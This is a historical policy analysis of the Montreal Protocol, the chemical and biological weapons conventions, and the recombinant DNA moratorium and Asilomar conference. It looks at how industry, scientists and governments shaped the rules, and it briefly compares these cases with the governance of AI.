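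Governments can act on the panels' findings quickly because the *Montreal Protocol* has a procedure called adjustment. Parties can use it to change the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. An ordinary amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Parties must try to reach consensus on an adjustment, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990 that majority has also had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

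The London meeting adopted both an adjustment and an amendment, and the adjustment took effect sooner. The adjustment, which changed the CFC limits, was adopted on 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals, took effect only in August 1992, after 20 parties had ratified it, and even then it did not bind parties that had not ratified it.

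Some adjustments are very small. In 1995 the parties lowered the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in some uses. A country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the parties cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

Parties have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote affects how they bargain. A government that refuses every compromise may be outvoted and bound anyway. Refusal carries much less risk in the IPCC, where a few governments have held up a timetable for almost three years.

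### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000 towards the levels that preceded the ozone hole. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

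More recent research suggests this was somewhat optimistic. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from these uses are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade, including the effect of spacecraft debris. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

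The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but that is not evidence that the treaty is failing. Scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), they think the hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had not declined.

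### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In June 1986 Joseph Steed, an environmental manager in its Freon division, and Mack McFarland, a company atmospheric scientist, modelled the effects of rising CFC production. New demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost aerosol sales. Almost every scenario produced significant ozone loss, and Steed and McFarland recommended that production rise no further. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

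DuPont still opposed deep cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*). Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group organised by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

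DuPont says it followed the science. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account. So does McFarland's position as the panel's only member from industry, which gave DuPont an expert of its own who could vouch for the results. Some political scientists argue more broadly that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded the American government and DuPont, and so changed everyone else's choices.

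But DuPont had not always responded to scientific warnings this way. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the company helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose further regulation.

The threat of regulation at home explains the 1986 decision better. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and they wanted a complete phase-out within a decade. DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. It had also learned from the aerosol ban what happens when one country regulates alone. A treaty that halved production by the end of the century would make cuts more slowly than the likely American rules, and it would bind European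 competitors such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI).

Critics prefer a third explanation, that DuPont expected to make money from substitutes. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profit margins, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would require difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs alone, and a business that sells 40 per cent as much at five times the price doubles its revenue. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont officials denied another popular theory, that the expiry of the company's patents had influenced them, and the basic compounds dated from the 1920s anyway.

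Profit, too, is only part of the explanation. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s but abandoned the research because customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. The substitutes were worth developing only if governments took CFCs off the market. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. Their evidence suggests that the ozone hole made regulation likely, which made the substitutes valuable, and that this in turn made a treaty attractive to DuPont. The Ozone Trends Panel then hastened the company's exit from CFCs, which it had been preparing for two years. A manager at ICI similarly said at the time that it had been clear CFCs would eventually disappear.

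DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, before DuPont could sell them a replacement for CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Environmentalists attacked the HCFC substitutes, which still destroy some ozone. Multinational Monitor (1990) accused the company of preserving a multibillion-dollar market through "a play on words". That was unfair to the better substitutes, such as HCFC-123, which has less than 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12. Congress nonetheless set an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC.

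The next generation, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down too, with the support of large producers that once again had newer products to sell. Companies that help bring about a treaty also influence what replaces the banned product, so governments need a way to restrict the replacement later.

### Chemical weapons: an industry that helped to design its own inspections

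The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans developing, producing, possessing or using chemical weapons. Its 193 member states also had to destroy any weapons they held. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections.

No new scientific finding led to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments had known for decades what nerve agents do. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s made a ban urgent, and governments were able to agree on one once the Cold War ended. Technical advice mattered mainly in working out how to check that thousands of ordinary chemical plants were not making weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but also to make mustard gas.

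Chemical manufacturers helped governments negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. Western companies had sold Iraq chemicals and equipment that it used for weapons, and the industry wanted to escape the bad publicity and a growing patchwork of export controls. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries told governments that they supported a ban. Companies opened working plants for trial inspections, from which negotiators learned what inspectors needed to see and the companies learned which secrets they could protect.

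The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and some ingredients that have almost no other use, all under very strict limits. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those with large commercial markets. Companies report their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the plants to check the figures and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Under a rule called managed access, a plant can cover equipment or restrict sampling to protect trade secrets, but its government must try to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

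Trade rules gave companies another reason to support the treaty. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years. The American industry's main association warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it 74 to 26, five days before the convention took effect.

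The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts appointed by its director-general. The board reports on new science before the review conferences held every five years and answers technical questions in between. After attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the director-general asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. The board has less influence than the ozone panels because the treaty does not tie its reports to a regular decision on tightening the rules.

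By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But the treaty's industry inspections were designed to stop companies' chemicals from being turned into weapons, and are much less useful against a government that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, but none ever has.

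### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Scientists had a more direct influence on the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1969 a group of experts reported to the UN secretary-general on the effects of chemical and biological weapons, while Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was urging the American government to give up biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them that November, partly because his advisers considered them unreliable and of little military use. States signed the convention in 1972, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and it took effect in March 1975.

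The Biological Weapons Convention has 188 parties but no provision for verification. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) explains that this is partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. In 1972 the lack of verification seemed acceptable to governments that did not think the weapons were worth having. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

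The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran a network of institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

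Imperiale and Casadevall nevertheless call the convention "a remarkable achievement in diplomacy" and point out that there is no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the same doubts about military usefulness that led Nixon to abandon the weapons could explain why nobody used them. The treaty was mainly meant to stop states from making the weapons, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union.

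From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and confidential business information. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, the negotiations collapsed.

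American drug companies had lobbied against much of the proposed inspection work. Their association, PhRMA, particularly opposed routine visits but was more open to investigations based on a specific suspicion. The companies had reason to fear inspections, because one sample of a microbe could contain the result of years of research, and anyone who obtained it could grow more. A chemical plant, by contrast, can often let inspectors confirm what it makes while hiding the details of its process. The drug companies also had not faced the bad publicity that had pushed chemical manufacturers to cooperate, and the draft offered them little in return.

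The companies were not mainly to blame for the failure. The US government had its own secrets to protect, including biodefence projects that the *New York Times* revealed that September, and several other governments wanted concessions unrelated to inspection. Still, an industry lobby had pressed the Senate to support the chemical treaty in 1997, and no comparable business group pressed the Bush administration to save the biological protocol.

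The biological convention has no standing scientific body either. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and its tasks included a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. Some governments want a small committee of selected experts, while others want the work open to experts from every member state, and drafts have tried to combine the two. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on a package that included the mechanism, but Russia's objections prevented consensus. The members met again in August 2025 and still did not agree. The dispute shows how hard it has become to change this treaty, even to add a scientific committee that would not need to enter factories.

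### When does it help to have few producers?

| | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of experts | Discovered the harm; panels report at least every four years | Advised on inspections and new agents; standing board | Advised before the ban; no standing board |
| Commercial producers | A few large chemical companies | A large industry with strong associations | Drug and biotechnology companies |
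| What companies could gain | A market for substitutes | Open trade and a better reputation | Very little |
| How members check | Reported data and air measurements | Declarations and inspections | Voluntary visits, or a complaint to the Security Council |

An agreement is easier to negotiate when there are few producers, but those producers can also organise against it more easily. DuPont and its allies did so successfully in the early 1980s, when the CFC market was as concentrated as it was in 1987.

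That changed partly because of the product. CFCs were a short list of compounds, which left little room for argument about what the treaty covered. They also made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so the company could survive losing that business. Chemical manufacturers gave up even less under the ban on chemical weapons, since hardly any of them sold such weapons.

The substitutes were more important, because the companies that lost the CFC market were the best placed to win the market for replacements. Their customers hardly noticed the higher prices, since the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. Producers also differed in what they stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that such differences allow "coalitions of the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists ally with companies that expect to profit from a rule. They doubted that this approach would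 work for climate change, where a few industries would bear heavy costs and the benefits would be spread widely.

Companies will also resist limits if they expect competitors to cheat. A modest number of factories made CFCs, and the gases stay in the air for decades, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Compliance with the ozone treaty can therefore be checked without relying on governments to be honest or companies to cooperate, whereas a biological weapons programme may leave no trace outside the building.

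AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but in little else. The most capable models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has a safer product that would earn more if governments banned the current one. Copies of a model are also as easy to hide as a microbe, although the data centres used to train it are not. A developer that had already spent heavily on safety might still welcome strict rules that its competitors would find expensive to meet, much as DuPont welcomed limits on ICI.

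## What happened in the recombinant DNA moratorium and at Asilomar?

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments only a year after learning how easy those experiments had become, and before anyone had fallen ill. DuPont, by comparison, gave up CFCs 14 years after chemists first warned about them. The biologists' moratorium rested solely on a published letter. By 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, had issued detailed safety rules that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants.

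### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying how a monkey virus called SV40 causes tumours. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to clone the virus's genes by attaching its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and putting the combination into *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, giving the laboratory a steady supply.

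Mertz described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and nobody knew whether it caused cancer in people. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying SV40 genes might escape and spread. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he discussed it with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

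Mertz's doubts went beyond safety. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that she thought society should decide whether it wanted genetic engineering, and that she told Berg she would not continue with the project. In 1972 she nevertheless helped make such work much easier. She and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme *Eco*RI leaves cut DNA with ends that stick to one another, so a researcher could join almost any two pieces by cutting both with it. Mertz used the method to make molecules combining SV40 with a plasmid. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them instead.

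Berg helped organise a small conference on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973, also at Asilomar. Some attendees thought the precautions were too burdensome. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Berg replied in effect that scientists would be playing "Russian roulette" with the health of people who relied on their judgement. He then had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Everyone in the laboratory had them, which meant that they had all been exposed to the virus and possibly infected, though nobody was ill.

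### From a vote to a moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire about an experiment he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and bacteria had copied the combined plasmid. The audience was enthusiastic but alarmed, and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the academy to study the risks and published their letter in *Science* that September. The academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee.

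By then Boyer and Cohen, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into bacteria, and by October they knew that the bacteria had copied it. If bacteria could copy frog genes, they might also copy genes for toxins or tumours. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some were planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg said. His own restraint had achieved little if others could do the work as soon as they received a plasmid.

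Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In July Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
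- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The moratorium clearly covered Berg's abandoned experiment and came close to covering the work that Boyer had announced in New Hampshire, but it did not cover the frog experiment. For animal DNA in general, the committee asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully, because many animal cells contain DNA that resembles tumour viruses. The moratorium was narrow, and most research in molecular biology continued.

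The committee also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory group to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments.

Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that they "universally observed" it, and Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach is known. The claim is still believable because few people had the necessary skills and materials, and the committee had promised a conference within months, so scientists who complied did not expect to wait long. The requests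 for plasmids suggest that the pause delayed work that people wanted to do.

Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. In an interview, Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled a colleague complaining that the Americans had created a "closed shop" by getting the first interesting results and then calling for a moratorium that kept everyone else out (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). There is no evidence that the signatories planned this, but Stanford did apply for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

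### The conference

The conference opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975 and lasted four days. The organisers were Berg, Singer, David Baltimore, Richard Roblin and the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner. They limited attendance to encourage frank discussion. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. They invited scientists who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, people who knew about its possible hazards, and others whom the session chairs chose.

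Most of those present therefore had a personal interest in seeing the research resume. They also understood the experiments and would have to follow any rules. Some useful outsiders were missing, such as Matthew Meselson, the campaigner against biological weapons, whom Cobb mentions. The organisers had excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda.

Working groups had met beforehand to prepare papers and proposals. They divided the science by the source of the DNA. One group dealt with bacteria and their plasmids, another with animal viruses, and a third with DNA from eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. A separate session covered legal and ethical questions.

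None of the groups could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, described this problem as "concentric circles of ignorance". After three days, the scientists still disagreed about how large the risks were.

On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists at Asilomar that courts might decide whether their experiments were acceptable. If a modified organism hurt a laboratory worker or a member of the public, the researcher and the university could face a ruinous lawsuit, even if other biologists thought the experiment reasonable. Accounts of the conference often treat this session as a turning point, and Grace lists legal liability among the factors that seem to have mattered. The risk of lawsuits probably made shared precautions more attractive, since a scientist who had ignored them would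 be hard to defend in court. But the published statement has no provision on liability, and the organisers wrote their draft the same night, so it is difficult to separate the lawyers' influence from the draft's.

Participants debated the draft section by section on the last day and voted on amended passages by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with safeguards, and almost everyone accepted that every experiment's design should include containment. Grace names three people who voted against the organisers' document: Watson, Cohen and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. All three had considered the hazards before. Watson and Cohen had signed the Berg letter, though Watson soon changed his mind about it, and Berg had consulted Lederberg before stopping his own experiment in 1971.

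Unlike government delegates at the IPCC, the participants did not approve the final wording. They left the organisers to revise the text to reflect the votes and any later comments. That April, Berg was still circulating new versions to his fellow organisers and waiting for Brenner's sections, which had gone astray in the mail (Berg 1975). The statement appeared in scientific journals in June.

The organisers also removed a section on compliance, because the conference had not got as far as discussing it and it applied mainly to American institutions. The scientists had therefore agreed on precautions but not on how to enforce them, and the organisers instead outlined a monitoring scheme in an appendix to their own report.

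### Matching containment to risk

The statement's main idea is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Brenner had already recommended graded categories of risk to a British committee, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*. A graded scale let scientists who disagreed about the danger agree on a procedure. It also offered a way around Kourilsky's problem, because researchers could start behind strong barriers, learn from the results, and relax or tighten the precautions.

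Physical barriers include air filters, sealed cabinets and restricted entry. They depend on people using them properly, and bacteria can leave the laboratory on a sleeve. The participants trusted biological barriers more: bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that cannot move into other hosts. Several people spent their free time at Asilomar designing such organisms. The Asilomar Conference statement predicted that these barriers could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but said that researchers must test them rigorously before relying on them.

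The statement set out four levels of containment. The NIH later used the same basic scale and called the physical levels P1 to P4.

| Level | Estimated risk | Main physical precautions | Host and plasmid or virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (P1) | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Ordinary |
| Low (P2) | A new organism, but probably no more harmful than the original | Limited access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Ordinary until safer ones are available |
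| Moderate (P3) | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves; filters; lower air pressure inside, so that air flows in | Much less able to multiply outside |
| High (P4) | Possibly severe | Airlocks; changes of clothing; showers; treatment of all waste | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory |

The Asilomar conference accepted experiments that put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, which the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer, provided they used a weakened host in a moderate-risk laboratory. It continued the moratorium only for work it considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory. This work included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

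### One experiment under the 1976 guidelines

The NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting as soon as the conference ended, and recommended the Asilomar statement as a temporary guide. Writing permanent rules took another 16 months. A draft from July 1975 drew many letters, mostly complaints that it was too lax. The committee had a new version written, and in December its members compared three texts line by line and voted on each item. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

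The guidelines had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The biological levels were labeled EK after *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not thrive in the gut.

- **EK1** meant standard K-12 with ordinary plasmids or viruses.
- **EK2** meant a specially weakened system. In laboratory tests imitating natural conditions, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going.
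- **EK3** meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including people or other primates.

A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion (10¹²) bacteria. If someone poured a litre of an EK2 strain down the drain, about 10,000 (10¹² ÷ 10⁸) might survive with the foreign DNA. Spilling a millilitre would leave about ten. These figures are rough, but they show why the rules combined weak bacteria with physical barriers and why large cultures caused particular concern.

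Suppose a biologist wanted to cut up all the DNA from an adult monkey's liver and clone the pieces at random. Nobody would know in advance which genes each bacterium had received. The DNA might include a dormant virus, and a monkey virus is more likely than a frog virus to infect people. The guidelines therefore required either a maximum-security laboratory (P4) with a weakened strain (EK2), or a less elaborate laboratory (P3) with a strain that had passed the additional tests (EK3).

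The requirements fell as the biologist learned more. If she purified a particular piece of monkey DNA before cloning it, and it contained no harmful genes, she could reduce either the physical or the biological containment by one step. Both P4 with EK2 and P3 with EK3 then became P3 with EK2. Once she had cloned a piece, studied it thoroughly and shown it to be harmless, she needed only P2 with EK1. Harmless genes from bacteria that already exchange DNA with *E. coli* in nature required only P1 with EK1, the lowest level.

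Some of this precision was illusory. The limit of one in 100 million was measurable, but the decision to require a stricter laboratory for monkey DNA than for frog DNA rested on plausible guesses about hidden viruses. The scientists at Asilomar had acknowledged this, and described their classifications as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience.

### Enforcement through grants

The NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. A researcher had to assess the hazards of a proposed experiment and choose the containment. A biohazards committee at the university then checked that the building, the equipment and the staff's training were adequate, and NIH reviewers made their own assessment when they considered the application. The national advisory committee judged whether weakened bacteria qualified as EK2 or EK3 and recommended changes to the rules.

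A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, a penalty the moratorium had not carried. The threat was effective because most of these scientists depended on public funds, and it required no new law. However, day-to-day supervision fell to the researcher's own colleagues, at an institution that also wanted the grant. Yi notes that scientists in San Francisco broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Laboratories without NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the agency could not enforce them on companies that paid for their own research.

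### How the rules reached Europe

The British government responded to the Berg letter the same month by appointing a committee under the biologist Eric Ashby. The committee reported in January 1975, before Asilomar, that suitable precautions could control the hazards. A later committee under Robert Williams wrote a British code of practice, published in the summer of 1976.

The British code required stricter physical containment than the American guidelines but gave less detail about weakened bacteria. It also relied less on fixed categories, and a national body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, considered experiments case by case. The group included representatives of laboratory workers and the public, whereas the NIH's committee initially had only scientists.

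In continental Europe, much of the advice came from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists founded in 1964. European governments paid for its fellowships and courses, and in December 1974 they gave it about $6,000 to send people to Asilomar. On the last day of the conference, several of its delegates drafted a report for EMBO's council. EMBO then set up a standing committee on recombinant DNA, which had no power to make rules but could advise any government that asked.

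Smaller countries in particular wanted that advice. At a meeting at Heathrow Airport in February 1976, the committee recommended that Western Europe outside Britain adopt the coming NIH guidelines. Hans Georg Zachau, a member from Munich, argued that Europeans could not realistically use rules very different from the American ones. After the British code appeared, the committee left each country to choose between it and the NIH guidelines.

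EMBO tried to influence the American rules as well as spread them. Its members attended the NIH's drafting meetings, and Weissmann wrote to a senior NIH official in February 1976 that the limited evidence did not justify "any further tightening". The journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence as a kind of "veto power". If Europeans rejected strict rules, American scientists could complain that they were falling behind foreign competitors.

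That complaint grew stronger after the rules took effect. Lennart Philipson, a member of EMBO's committee, and Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute wanted to clone DNA from an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. EMBO's committee and the French authorities allowed this in a P3 laboratory, while American scientists would have needed a P4 laboratory. In December 1977 John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing experiments the United States still barred.

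A month later the NIH and EMBO held a workshop for virologists in Ascot, England. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations in revised guidelines at the end of 1978. It also shifted the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

Competition and evidence both encouraged looser rules, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. EMBO had ordered an experiment to test whether bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, could spread infection. Its committee called for looser rules in November 1977, before the experiment was finished, relying on other evidence that K-12 bacteria were safe. The results, which the committee discussed in 1980, supported its position. None of the recombinant molecules was as infectious as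 the virus's own DNA, and most were much less infectious.

By then European governments had paid for a high-risk containment laboratory in Heidelberg, which EMBO's members had requested in 1974 so that Europeans could do the experiments the Americans considered most dangerous. The relaxed rules soon made the laboratory obsolete.

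## Did Asilomar succeed?

The scientists at Asilomar got their research restarted, and it caused no serious harm in the years that followed. Imperiale and Casadevall call this "a remarkable success story". But most of the experiments were harmless and would have gone just as well without precautions. A fairer test is whether the precautions made sense in 1975, when nobody knew that, and whether the people who might have been hurt had any say. The precautions were mostly reasonable, but the public had almost no say until a city council in Massachusetts intervened.

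### The feared hazards

Grace, who studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a precedent for work on AI risk, found wide agreement that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. Biologists have since learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the laboratory combinations were less novel than they seemed. Someone could still create and release a dangerous organism by accident, but this is very unlikely. David Baltimore told Grace in 2015 that even a weapons maker would do better to start with a natural pathogen than an engineered one.

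The fears were therefore exaggerated, but that does not make the people who held them foolish. Most had said only that nobody could rule out a disaster.

### Were the precautions sensible at the time?

Grace separates how a decision turned out from whether it was good in expectation, given what people knew when they made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths (0.001 × 100,000). Precautions that halve the chance save 50 lives in expectation, and are worth taking if their harms, including any deaths from slower medical research, are smaller than that benefit. But 999 times out of 1,000, no epidemic would have happened even without the precautions, so they will look like wasted effort.

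Nobody at Asilomar had real numbers for this calculation. Grace found no strong evidence that the world had been close to danger, and no strong argument for safety that the scientists should have noticed. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace tentatively sides with the majority in 1975, who thought the risk was worth acting on.

That majority accepted restrictions even though most of its members wanted to do the experiments, which is some evidence that the concern was reasonable. Their interest in the work would have biased them towards thinking it safe. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues tended to think their own work safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if his own research had been at stake.

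A few participants thought the conference was a mistake. Boyer called it "a nightmare" and "counterproductive", and Cohen said people with contrary views were afraid to express them. If Cohen was right, the scientists agreed less than the lopsided vote on the last day suggested.

It is less certain whether the precautions would have worked against a real hazard. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on what escapes. If organisms that cause stomach aches escape about once a month, procedures that halve the rate prevent half the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same procedures are nearly worthless, because they delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

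In that case the scientists would have had to stop altogether, and it is not clear that they would have. They had shown some restraint by holding a moratorium and keeping a few experiments off limits. But many wanted to get back to work and avoid outside regulation, and a sizeable minority believed on principle that nobody should constrain science. Grace doubts that a general sense of moderate danger, without strong evidence, would have persuaded them to stop.

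The rules had one benefit whether or not the hazard was real. Molecular biology had attracted newcomers from other fields who had never been trained to handle microbes, and their habits shocked experienced microbiologists. Asilomar forced the newcomers to learn to handle microbes safely. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both told Grace that better laboratory safety was among its most important results.

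### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

Yi cites the discovery of introns as another reason the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, besides the competition from Europe and the virus studies described earlier. Introns are stretches inside animal and plant genes that a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a natural animal gene would be unlikely to work inside them. That weakened the case for strict rules on randomly cloned animal DNA.

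Laboratories made enormous numbers of recombinant organisms over several years, and Berg told Grace that nothing of serious consequence happened. The NIH could change its rules without asking Congress, and by 2010 it had done so nearly 30 times. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. The guidelines still exist, and the NIH has tightened them in some areas and extended them to synthetic DNA.

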